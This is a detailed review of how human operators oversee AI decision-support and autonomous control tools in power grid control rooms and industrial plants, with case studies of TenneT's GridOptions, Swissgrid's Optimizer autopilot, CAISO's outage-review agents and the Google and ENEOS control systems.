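A confidence score for each recommendation might show the operator which ones to doubt. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the tool marks 100 as low-confidence, including 40 of the wrong ones. Then 40 percent of the marked recommendations are wrong, compared with about 1 percent of the others. An operator who has time to check all 1,000 for 30 seconds each could instead spend 5 minutes on each of the 100 marked ones.

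If the marks have nothing to do with the errors, only about 5 of the 50 will be among the 100, and the operator will be checking the wrong cases. Even a good score may fail when a sensor sticks at a normal value, because the tool can assign high confidence to a false reading.

Experiments on showing people the AI's confidence have had conflicting results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence significantly improved how well participants matched their reliance to the AI's correctness, while text and visual explanations did not. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates in their ship-collision task. Neither experiment provides much evidence about control rooms, where an operator would see the scores for months and learn how far to believe them.

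Grid researchers have started with confidence scores for machine learning. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2023) describes work on these scores by Tim Yin and Corey Fallon, using data from the grid in the eastern United States. Yin said that many operators do not trust machine learning, which suggests that a good score might do as much to reduce under-reliance as to help operators catch errors. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that GridOptions, TenneT's tool for switching plans, still needed estimates of uncertainty.

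### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In a control room, the software could hide its suggested cause until the operator enters a suspected one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation, in an experiment with 199 people. It compared them with two simple kinds of explanation and with no AI. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with the explanations. They were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, although those people may have needed the help least.

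Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forms of it failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants often found the forcing designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. Operators who feel that way might enter any answer just to get to the advice.

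Reducing over-reliance is also not enough reason to recommend forcing, because people who accept less advice overall will accept less bad advice too. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up for a better one. A test on operators would therefore need to count the good recommendations they rejected as well as the bad ones they accepted.

On the grid, the greatest obstacle to having operators make their own plan first is time. German operators need about 45 minutes to find a switching plan by hand, so an operator who had to do this before seeing the tool's plans would lose the benefit of the tool. Asking operators only to name the most dangerous outage first would take far less time. A grid company could also ask for a complete plan in only one case in 20, on days with time to spare. This would add just over 2 minutes per case on average, and would give operators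 practice in the skill that Bainbridge expected them to lose.

Amazu and colleagues recommended hiding advice until the operator asks for it. A tool could still sound the early warning at once and hold back only the recommended action. Nobody has yet shown with control room operators that this is better than displaying everything.

### Several options with evidence

*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) criticises AI tools that "recommend and defend", meaning they give one answer and then reasons to accept it. It favours Miller's proposal that the tool give evidence for and against the options a person is considering and let the person decide. Tools such as GridOptions do part of this by showing the operator several switching plans, but they don't necessarily show what is wrong with each one.

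*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested a related idea on professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the company preferred Hanover and the AI recommended it, but the airport was running out of capacity. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic there. There were eight pilots in each group:

| Support | Over-reliant pilots |
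|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about the options, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations together | 3 of 8 |

The recommendation almost certainly did harm in this scenario. If it had no effect, a rise from one pilot to six or more would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The evidence that hints were safer is much weaker, since a gap as large as the one between six and four would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The hints could also mislead, because the system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin. The researchers thought this might have biased pilots who saw no recommendation.

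*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This counts against tools that show evidence without a recommendation, at least when people are short of time.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a new display design that helps operators decide which procedure to enter after something goes wrong. The display can show alternatives alongside the leading diagnosis, with a confidence level for each and the variables behind it. It can also show whether the plant meets the conditions for entering each procedure, and it estimates how long the operator has before the reactor shuts down automatically.

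The display also checks for faulty instruments, which could help when the operator and the AI depend on the same bad sensor. However, the main screen shows one diagnosis in a yellow panel, and the operator has to select it to see the others. An operator in a hurry may see only one recommendation, as with a simpler tool, and the display does not adapt to the operator's workload. Cho and Lee present only the design, so nobody knows yet how often operators would open the alternatives or whether seeing them would change a decision.

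### Practice with the tool's mistakes

Telling people that a tool can fail is easy, and the EU AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but letting people experience the failures may work better. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who experienced rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though thorough checking does not always expose a wrong diagnosis.

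*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether people can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. The paper uses healthcare as its example and reports no results. With a tool that is right 99.5 percent of the time, one drill for every 200 recommendations would double the number of errors an operator encounters.

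A control room would have to run its drills in a simulator, because planting bad advice in a live system could cause an accident. The drills would also need to include some good advice that looks odd. Otherwise operators could pass by rejecting anything unfamiliar, and drills meant to reduce over-reliance would teach them to trust the AI too little.

PNNL is developing training for grid operators in its simulated control room, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC). *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes earlier sessions with four utilities, in which the trainer paused to ask operators what had changed on the grid, what it meant and what would happen next. The researchers found that situation awareness did not fully capture how the operators thought, because operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response.

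The new course lasts 12 hours. Operators first handle a simulated event without guidance, then learn and practise techniques for assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action. The final exercise involves several operators. PNNL's *Proposed Critical Thinking Metrics for Power Grid Trainees* (2026) lists measures of critical thinking, situation awareness and observed behaviour for judging the course.

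One behavioural measure compares the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = shared steps / (shared steps + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order / all shared steps

Steps can count as being in the right order even if other steps come between them. Suppose the ideal sequence is alarms, grid diagram, generation and voltage, and an operator opens the grid diagram, alarms, generation and weather. Three steps match, one is extra (weather) and one is missing (voltage), so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60 percent. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 2/3, or 67 percent.

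Scoring operators against an ideal sequence of displays is a convenient way to find gaps in their routine, but it could penalise good checking. An operator who opens another display to test a doubtful recommendation loses points if that display is not in the sequence.

PNNL's AI literacy training addresses the tool's mistakes more directly. It teaches non-specialists to judge a model's performance, its robustness and the quality of its data. In a version for a particular tool, operators study examples the model classified correctly and examples it misclassified, sort them, and note what distinguishes them. This could teach operators which recommendations to doubt, though they might have to relearn this whenever developers retrain the model.

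Fallon gives no results for either kind of training. Comparing the first and last exercises in the critical thinking course could show improvement, but attributing it to the lessons would require a second group that had only the simulator practice. An evaluation of the AI literacy training would need to measure how much wrong advice operators catch afterward, how much good advice they reject, and how long any change lasts.

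### Advice that adapts to workload

An operator in an alarm flood may need different help from one on a quiet night. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a system for digital nuclear control rooms that adjusts what its AI is allowed to do based on the operator's likely workload and risk of error.

The system identifies the event from plant data and finds the relevant procedure. It then works out which screens the operator must open and which buttons to press. A computer model of human thought simulates the operator doing this and estimates how long it takes, while a language model uses the circumstances to estimate the risk of a mistake. A program called the safety gate combines the estimates. If the risk is low, the AI may help with minor tasks such as finding a screen. If the risk is high, the AI may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve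 the actions.

The time estimate is a probability distribution. If the median time for a task is *m* and the operator has *t* minutes, the chance of running out of time is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.28 is a standard value for the spread. For a task with a median of 5 minutes, an operator who has 7 minutes runs out of time in about 11 percent of cases. With 10 minutes, the figure falls below 1 percent.

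The evidence for the system is slight. Xiao and colleagues had three graduate students carry out reactor shutdown procedures in a simulator, though they also refer to six participants. The system's predictions of time and workload agreed with cursor records and questionnaires. No licensed operators took part, and Xiao and colleagues describe no trial in which the advice was wrong and no comparison of decisions made with and without the gate.

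The system also predicts workload instead of measuring it, so it can't detect when an operator is tired or distracted for reasons outside the model. Xiao and colleagues plan to add eye-tracking and brain-activity data later. Estimating the risk of a mistake can take up to 150 seconds, half the time PJM's operators have when a line exceeds its load-dump rating.

A more basic problem is that the gate requires human approval when it predicts that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to check anything. This prevents the AI from acting alone at a dangerous moment, but it also gives a busy person another decision to make. Experiments that give overloaded crews wrong advice could show whether they use the approval step to catch errors or approve the advice without checking it.

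## AI tools in daily use in grid control rooms

Operators who use an advisory tool every day learn whether it is worth their time, which a simulator session can hardly test. But daily use seldom reveals how many of the tool's errors they catch. Two European grid companies have described their experience in some detail. TenneT kept its tool, GridOptions, purely advisory. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, began with an advisory tool that operators hardly used and then let it act by itself.

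### How GridOptions searches for switching plans

GridOptions relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. The lines at a substation connect to metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler separates the lines into two groups, so power takes different routes through the surrounding grid. Rerouting power this way avoids the cost of redispatch.

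*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of the tool that covers nine substations in the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Land there is relatively cheap, and the rapid building of solar parks has produced flows that operators are not used to. Operators check every evening whether the next day's forecast flows are safe, so they can wait about an hour for the tool's answer.

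The tool first runs a simplified calculation of the flows for every permitted arrangement of the nine substations, at every time step of the day and after any single outage. It leaves out arrangements with more than three open couplers and any that would cut off part of the grid after an outage. It then selects the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches, making sure that each time step has several options.

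Next, it combines these arrangements into strategies that each set the connections for a whole day. Each move from one time step to the next gets a penalty based on five factors: the load on the lines in normal operation, the load after an outage, how often the connections change, how many couplers are open and how much switching each change takes. An algorithm then finds the sequence of arrangements with the lowest total penalty, much as a navigation program finds the shortest route.

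The best strategy depends on the weight given to each penalty. Suppose a line would run at 98 percent of its limit for four hours, and two switching actions would bring it down to 90 percent. If each percentage point adds 1 to the penalty per hour and each action adds 5, the total is 4 × 98 = 392 for leaving the grid alone and 4 × 90 + 2 × 5 = 370 for switching, so switching is better. If each action adds 20, the total for switching rises to 400 and doing nothing is better. GridOptions repeats the calculation with many random weightings to build a large collection of strategies, each the best under at least one weighting.

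It then groups the strategies by the substations they involve and picks a few from each group, including the best one for each objective. This leaves about 20 to 30 strategies for the day. The program that operators already use for flow calculations checks each one in full, and a dashboard displays the results.

### Several options, from a fixed list

TenneT shows several strategies because the objectives conflict and because an operator may have information that was not available when the calculation ran. Operators prefer to keep all couplers closed if that is safe, so the dashboard lists this default alongside the alternatives. For each strategy, it shows the heaviest line loading at every time step, in yellow or red if the loading passes a warning threshold. The operator can also open a table of the flows after each possible outage and a drawing of the switches that must change.

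In the tool's first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of new ones every day. Computing new strategies daily would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans every evening before they could safely use one. The search for new strategies runs separately on data from past days, and the developers update the list from time to time, perhaps monthly, after going through the new strategies with the operators. In the evening, the tool only calculates how the listed strategies would perform the next day.

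This is a sensible way to divide the checking. If the operators spend an hour discussing a new strategy and it stays on the list for 30 evenings, the review averages two minutes per evening. Anyone with doubts can raise them without a deadline, and the operator on shift then only has to judge whether a familiar plan suits tomorrow's flows. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

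Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, enough to clear a mild overload but not a severe one. They also found these strategies significantly better than those operators often consider, but give no figures for that comparison. These are calculated results for the plans on offer, so they don't show which plans operators chose or how well those plans worked.

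The results also depend on day-ahead forecast data, which usually contain errors. The developers suggest recalculating the strategies later with the actual state of the grid. If TenneT did this for every strategy on the list, including the ones operators turned down, it could count how often an operator chose a strategy that failed when a better one was available. That would come close to measuring over-reliance and under-reliance in daily use, without planted errors.

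### What the eight users' test could measure

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each had a separate session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks on the dashboard. Three then did a second session, in which they carried out a few larger tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, and afterwards rated the tool's usability and their workload.

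| Measure | Users | Score out of 100 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 | Whether operators found the right steps on the dashboard, with or without help |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 | Ratings of how easy the tool was to learn and use |
| Workload | 3 | 0 | NASA-TLX ratings, where a lower score means less effort |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 | Confidence in AI tools, familiarity with them and willingness to use them |

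Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no poor advice, so it cannot show whether operators catch errors. The task success score shows that they could use the dashboard. Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

The usability and workload scores come from only three people, and the researchers chose two of them because they had done so well in the first session. The researchers wanted to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the ratings, but this choice makes the ratings a poor guide to what a new user would think. A workload of zero is also hard to interpret. It may mean the dashboard is very clear, but operators looking hard for flaws in a strategy would probably have reported some mental effort.

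The study did not measure how often GridOptions' strategies fail, so a trust score of 69 does not show whether the operators trusted it too much or too little. The operators were largely unfamiliar with AI tools and neutral about relying on them, though they expected AI to be useful in their work.

In the recordings, all three operators followed almost the same sequence of 20 steps to check the advice. They looked at the default strategy, found the congested hours, opened the detailed flows, brought up the alternatives and picked the best one. They then looked at the evidence for that strategy by opening its detailed flows too. At times they didn't look at the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones the strategy involved.

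However, every check in the sequence takes place inside GridOptions. If the forecast or the grid model were wrong, the error would affect both the default and the alternatives, and none of the 20 steps would expose it. The researchers gave the tool a perfect score for design accuracy because the operators did only what the designers had expected. As evidence of oversight, it might have been more encouraging if an operator had stopped to compare the forecast with another source.

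Viebahn and colleagues also write that giving evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is a good reason for the design, but their evaluation did not test the claim. To test it, they would have to slip a flawed strategy into the list and compare the operators' choices with those of operators given a single recommendation.

### Letting the operator steer the search

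The evaluation was part of AI4REALNET, a European Union research project on AI for operating critical networks. Its researchers describe GridOptions as working in "assistance" mode, in which the operator makes every decision and carries out every action. They expect that later versions might add a "teaming" mode, in which the operator and the tool work out a plan together.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, drew up designs for operators and AI to work together. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, they asked operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the forecast may be wrong, whereas when a line fails unexpectedly, the problem is clear but they have to act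 at once.

The designs therefore differ by time frame. After a sudden outage, the operator would tell the tool which region to focus on and limit the search to less than five minutes. When planning a day ahead, the operator would pick two conflicting forecasts, ask for strategies for each, and have the tool test each strategy against the other forecast. This would help with errors that the current workflow cannot expose, because a plan that works under both forecasts depends less on either being right.

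An operator who steers the search may limit it to the wrong region, and the tool will then return plans that are correctly calculated but don't address the actual problem. So far, Koster and colleagues have produced interaction patterns and interface proposals. An experiment would be needed to establish whether operators who set the limits themselves notice more flaws in the resulting plans or become attached to plans they helped to make.

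### The advisory tool that Swiss operators hardly used

Generation and consumption on a grid have to match at every moment. Swissgrid covers the difference with control energy, which it buys from power stations, storage plants and large consumers that can change their output or demand at short notice. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* describes secondary and tertiary control energy. Secondary energy responds automatically and reaches full power in five minutes, but it is expensive. Tertiary energy is generally cheaper, but plants need at least 2.5 minutes' notice and then 10 minutes to reach full power. Swissgrid can therefore save money by forecasting an imbalance and ordering tertiary energy before it needs secondary energy.

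The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance and market prices and works out which energy to activate. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, operators have hardly any time to do this analysis by hand on a busy day, and the problem is too complex for a person to consistently find the cheapest solution.

Swissgrid's AI tool grew out of several master's theses, and control room operators were sceptical of the first prototype, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company's own account of the project. Operators had been activating control energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid then brought a team of interns into the control centre, who helped to raise usage.

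The teams decided at a meeting simply to try automation, then turned the advisory tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. The roadmap dates the tool's first use to May 2024 and the autopilot to April 2025, so the advisory stage lasted about eleven months.

This looks like under-reliance, though Steiner gives no figures for how good the recommendations were during those months. The operators doubted the machine and also lacked the time to use it, and better evidence might have overcome only the doubts. Swissgrid activates tertiary energy in 15-minute blocks, so spending two minutes on a recommendation for each of the day's 96 blocks would take more than three hours.

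The interns addressed the shortage of time, but the project's stated goal was to maximize the usage rate. That is a poor target for an advisory tool because following wrong advice also raises the rate. Steiner does not explain whether the interns judged the recommendations or only carried them out. If they only carried them out, human approval had become a formality before Swissgrid abolished it.

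### From approval to autopilot

The Optimizer now activates control energy without operator approval, up to a threshold that Swissgrid (2026) does not specify in its 2025 results. Operators still regularly check and categorise the results. These reviews can reveal a pattern of bad activations but cannot stop one that has already happened. Operators can presumably switch the autopilot off, which would put them on the loop. Swissgrid's *Intern Machine Learning & Automation (80-100%)* (2025), a job advertisement from the month before the autopilot started, described the autopilot's purpose as "eliminating the need for manual interventions".

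There is a good case for dropping the approval step here. If the Optimizer misjudges an ordinary imbalance, the automatic secondary reserve makes up the difference, so the mistake costs money but doesn't cause a blackout. Missing a wrong activation then does about as much harm as blocking a right one. In the earlier example of a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, oversight improved results only if catching an error prevented at least 1.27 times the harm of a needless override. If the two harms are about equal, the operator in that example would make the results worse even if checking took no time.

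The argument is weaker on extreme days. The roadmap describes periods, mainly during the day in summer, when Swissgrid had to use every secondary energy bid it had. A bad forecast then could leave the grid short of reserves, so catching the error would be far more valuable. The threshold may be meant to return such cases to the operators. If so, they face the problem Bainbridge described, because the autopilot makes the routine decisions they used to practise on.

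### How much the autopilot saved

Swissgrid puts the saving at about €20 million in 2025. It spent 177.3 million Swiss francs on control energy that year, so without the saving it would have spent roughly a tenth more. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* gives the saving as "tens of millions of francs", which may include savings from 2024. Swissgrid does not explain in the press release how it calculated its figure.

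The calculation matters because other things improved in the same year. The roadmap reports significantly fewer extreme events in 2025 than in 2024, partly because Swissgrid and the industry had made solar forecasts more accurate. Swissgrid's wider procurement costs fell by 222 million francs, which the company attributes partly to the Optimizer. The €20 million is less than a tenth of that fall, so most of it must have had other causes.

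The eleven advisory months could provide a much better estimate. For each quarter-hour, Swissgrid could compare the tool's recommendation, the operators' action and the resulting imbalance, then calculate what each choice would have cost. It could also see whether the operators' refusals had been costly, and whether there were conditions in which they had done better than the tool. Rejected advice is easier to judge here than on most of the grid because the imbalance can be measured afterwards, whereas the effect of a rejected switching plan has to be simulated.

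Swissgrid evidently intends to keep some figures of this kind, since Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), another job advertisement, makes engineers responsible for tracking the "real-world gains and losses" that their part of the autopilot generates. However, the press release, the project page and Steiner's article do not report how many activations were wrong or how often operators stepped in. The published evidence supports the claim that automation cut costs by an uncertain amount, but it does not show how well the remaining human supervision works.

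### Language models that read the rulebook

GridOptions and the Optimizer work with numbers, but much of what operators need to know is in writing. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) note in *eGridGPT* that the NERC standards alone run to 1,926 pages, and that operators must also follow regional rules and company procedures. Their proposed assistant, eGridGPT, from a US national laboratory, uses a language model to search this material and suggest actions. It would test them in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the grid, and recommend the best one.

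Choi and colleagues explain that the operator makes the final decision because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. These are reasons to have a person responsible for the decision, but they don't make that person better at judging the suggestions.

The report's case study covers a different task, matching equipment names across two models of the same grid. Control rooms and planning departments keep separate models, and the same transformer may have a different name in each. The researchers used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to match the names. They then simulated an event on the converted model, and the results closely matched those from the control room's own model. This could save engineers a lot of tedious work, but the case study involved no operators and no decisions about the grid.

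If a digital twin relies on names that a language model has matched, a matching error could distort the simulation meant to test the language model's advice.

The laboratory's summary calls *eGridGPT* "an innovative concept", and Choi's *Control Room of the Future* lists several substantial obstacles to putting it into a control room. Confidentiality agreements prevent grid data from being used for training, security rules keep utilities from using the cloud, and it is unclear how an AI would fit into a system that certifies human operators. Another obstacle is that an AI may not have been trained on the most extreme events. Operators have little experience of those events either, so they may be least able to correct the tool when it is most likely to be wrong.

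Other US laboratories are working on similar assistants. Argonne National Laboratory describes GridMind, which runs grid calculations on request, as a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested whether a language model could turn questions about extreme temperatures into correct database queries. The model got all 64 queries right.

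The 64 queries covered two kinds of question, repeated for 16 regions and two types of event, so they covered little of the variety of things an operator might ask. Even if they had been a random sample, a system that failed on 2 percent of questions would have had a better than one in four chance of a perfect score. Chaturvedi and colleagues want more tests with differently worded questions. Even with correct answers from a database, an operator still has to decide what to do.

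### Outage review in California

The California Independent System Operator, which runs the grid for most of California, has gone further and put language-model agents into live use. The details come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the software with the operator, so this is a supplier's description of its own product.

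The agents help review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. The California company also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours, or roughly three and a half minutes each. One agent now reviews the next day's requests every night, compares them with past outages, checks the modelling and market impact, and flags anything unusual. It handles more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, about one second each.

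Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Most of the work described is preparation for the next day, although Khuhro presents the system as proof that such AI works in a live control room. Reviewers therefore have time to check the work, and if they distrust a flag, they can examine the request as they did before the system was introduced.

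All the reported results are about speed and convenience. Looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes, and operators have a new display of spare generating capacity across the region. Khuhro does not report how many flags were correct, how many problems the agents missed, or how many hours reviewers now spend. The reviewers' hours would show whether the nightly analysis saves people time or adds to their work.

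The panel also heard from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research organisation. EPRI wants AI to help operators interpret alarms, weigh options and take action, with a human in the loop and manual control always available. Its joint programme, OpenPowerAI, brings utilities and suppliers together to choose uses for AI and demonstrate tools. EPRI is also exploring ways to keep operational data separate from the model, or to run the model entirely on a utility's own computers. Khuhro describes this as collaborative development work and reports no measured effect on operators' decisions.

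Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models can invent types of data that do not exist and can ignore instructions, for example by writing a query in the wrong language. Anderson recommends giving them well-structured data, having them call conventional power-flow programs, and then rerunning the contingency analysis on any action they recommend. This should catch a plan that would overload a line, but it will not catch one based on out-of-date measurements, so Anderson also insists on guarantees that the data are fresh.

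An audience member asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing AI with established methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. But people are a weak defence against missed events if the software determines what they look at. Suppose 20 of 700 outage requests have a serious problem, and the agent flags 18 of them along with 50 that have none. Reviewers who read only the 68 flagged requests do about a tenth of the work but miss the other two problems. Reading all 700 with equal care would catch those two but save hardly any time.

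A grid company could avoid this choice by having reviewers check a small random sample of unflagged requests every day without telling them the agent's verdict. With the numbers above, reviewing 30 requests a day would take under two hours, and over 100 days the sample would contain nine or ten problems that the agent had missed. If the company mixed in flagged requests, again without the verdict, it could also measure how often reviewers find a problem unaided. It would then have separate error rates for the agent and the reviewers.

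## AI tools in daily use in power stations and industrial plants

Several industrial companies have AI tools that, like Swissgrid's Optimizer, began by recommending settings to operators and now adjust the equipment directly. Other plants use AI to warn engineers about failing machines or to search documents, and a person still decides what to do. Nearly all the published results come from companies that own or sell the tools, and these companies report figures on energy and money far more often than on human decisions.

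### From recommended settings to direct control

In 2016 Google and DeepMind introduced a tool that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. They learned some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work.

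The version Google announced in 2018 controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different actions would use, and chooses among those that meet its safety constraints. It makes 288 decisions a day, far too many for a person to check one by one.

Operators now set limits instead of approving actions. The AI's actions must satisfy constraints that the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system then checks those actions against a second set. The AI also discards low-confidence actions. Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Setting limits in advance resembles the way engineers control a protection relay through its settings. The limits can stop a dangerous action, but a merely wasteful one may pass both checks unnoticed.

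ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, kept human approval for longer. At its Yokkaichi plant, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes how the two companies trained an AI on a simulator to take over this job, and retrained it if engineers could not explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The students in the formaldehyde-plant experiment had a similar role, but for only one session.

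The companies intended those six months to reduce risk and build trust, and their published accounts do not include how many recommendations the operators refused, or whether they were right to. Those figures could have been the best data anywhere on how operators judge advice. If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes around the clock, operators saw about 17,500 of them. Even a tool that was right 99.5 percent of the time would have made nearly 90 mistakes, about as many as researchers need for a reasonable estimate of the share that operators catch.

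The AI then ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that several operators phoned a colleague during this period to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it themselves but evidently felt they needed permission, so the lack of takeovers doesn't show that they had no doubts. It is also unclear whether the moves they noticed were mistakes or were good but unfamiliar.

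The staff now say operators are comfortable with the AI, and they rate it 100 percent reliable. Their confidence has some basis, since the AI has run for more than four years. But Parasuraman and Manzey would expect people this confident to monitor it less closely.

Fixed rules outside the AI limit its actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can return to conventional control. But conventional control of these two valves meant adjusting them by hand, and operators who do not practise would be returning to a job they have hardly done for four years.

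| Site | Reported result | Compared with | Human decisions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control | None |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | 40% less steam and related CO2 | Manual control | No takeover in the first 35 days |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | Higher efficiency, no figure | Manual control | None |

The companies reported all of these results themselves. Google's improvement grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to additional data. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still quotes a 40 percent cut in cooling energy for the system that Google began deploying in 2016. The Yokkaichi figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023). Neither company compares direct control with the same AI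 under human approval, so nobody can tell how much of the savings the approval step had lost or what problems it had prevented.

Yokogawa has since taken the method to a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several AI agents there control the removal of acid gases. The companies introduced them in three phases and kept the safety functions of the existing control system. Initial results show that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and a detailed evaluation is under way.

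ENEOS, the parent group of ENEOS Materials, developed a separate system with the AI company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. Skilled operators used to run the refinery's units around the clock, and many of them are getting older. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) gives the resulting shortage as the reason for the project and reports a successful two-day trial on a unit that extracts butadiene. The AI has run that unit continuously since January 2023, adjusting nine valves, according to ENEOS (2023). A year later it began running a crude oil distillation unit, where it monitors 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves, according to ENEOS (2024).

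These announcements leave out which limits are outside the AI's control, what the operators now do and how often they step in. These omissions are serious because replacing experienced operators with automation risks the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about.

### From a warning to a work order

AI that predicts equipment failures usually gives people days or weeks to respond. Makansi, in *DIAGNOSTICS, PROGNOSTICS*, describes how power companies organised this work around 2013. Each plant sends its measurements to a central monitoring centre, where software compares them with patterns from past operation, often every ten minutes, and flags deviations still too small to set off an alarm in the control room. A specialist at the centre decides whether the warning is plausible and, if so, notifies the plant. Staff there inspect the machine and, if they find a fault, plan the repair.

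In one case, vibration in a gas turbine's generator rose from less than a thousandth of an inch to as much as two thousandths. Plant staff opened an inspection port, found two damaged connectors and repaired them before the next season. The inspection was a much better check than looking at the data again, because it did not depend on the sensors that had produced the warning.

Faulty sensors, rather than failing machines, often cause the warnings. At one company, half of the centre's warnings concerned faulty instruments, and other companies reported up to 70 percent, especially while they were still training their models. These warnings had some use, since one company found more than 500 instrument problems this way, though its plants already knew about many of them and had given them low priority. A company that counts such warnings as correct will report much higher accuracy than one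 that counts only warnings about failing machines.

False warnings also damage relations between the centre and the plant. Plant staff, who in many places already resented the centre as "big brother", received emails and reports that got in the way of their work. The centres responded by vetting every warning before passing it on, which shifted the work to their own specialists. At Duke Energy, a large US power company, five analysts use more than 11,000 models to monitor 87 percent of the company's generating fleet, according to *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story*, a page from the software's supplier, AVEVA. If each model produced one false warning a year, the team would get 30 a day, or six per analyst, which would take each analyst three hours at half an hour per warning. If each model produced one a month, each analyst would get 72 a day and could not investigate them properly.

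Dismissing a real warning can cost far more than this. AVEVA says one early catch at Duke in 2016 saved over $34 million. GE reports that its turbine monitoring centre helped customers more than 8,000 times in 2014 and saved them $70 million, an average of less than $9,000 per case. Both figures are suppliers' estimates of damage that never happened. If they are even roughly right, a few warnings are worth millions of dollars, while most are worth comparatively little.

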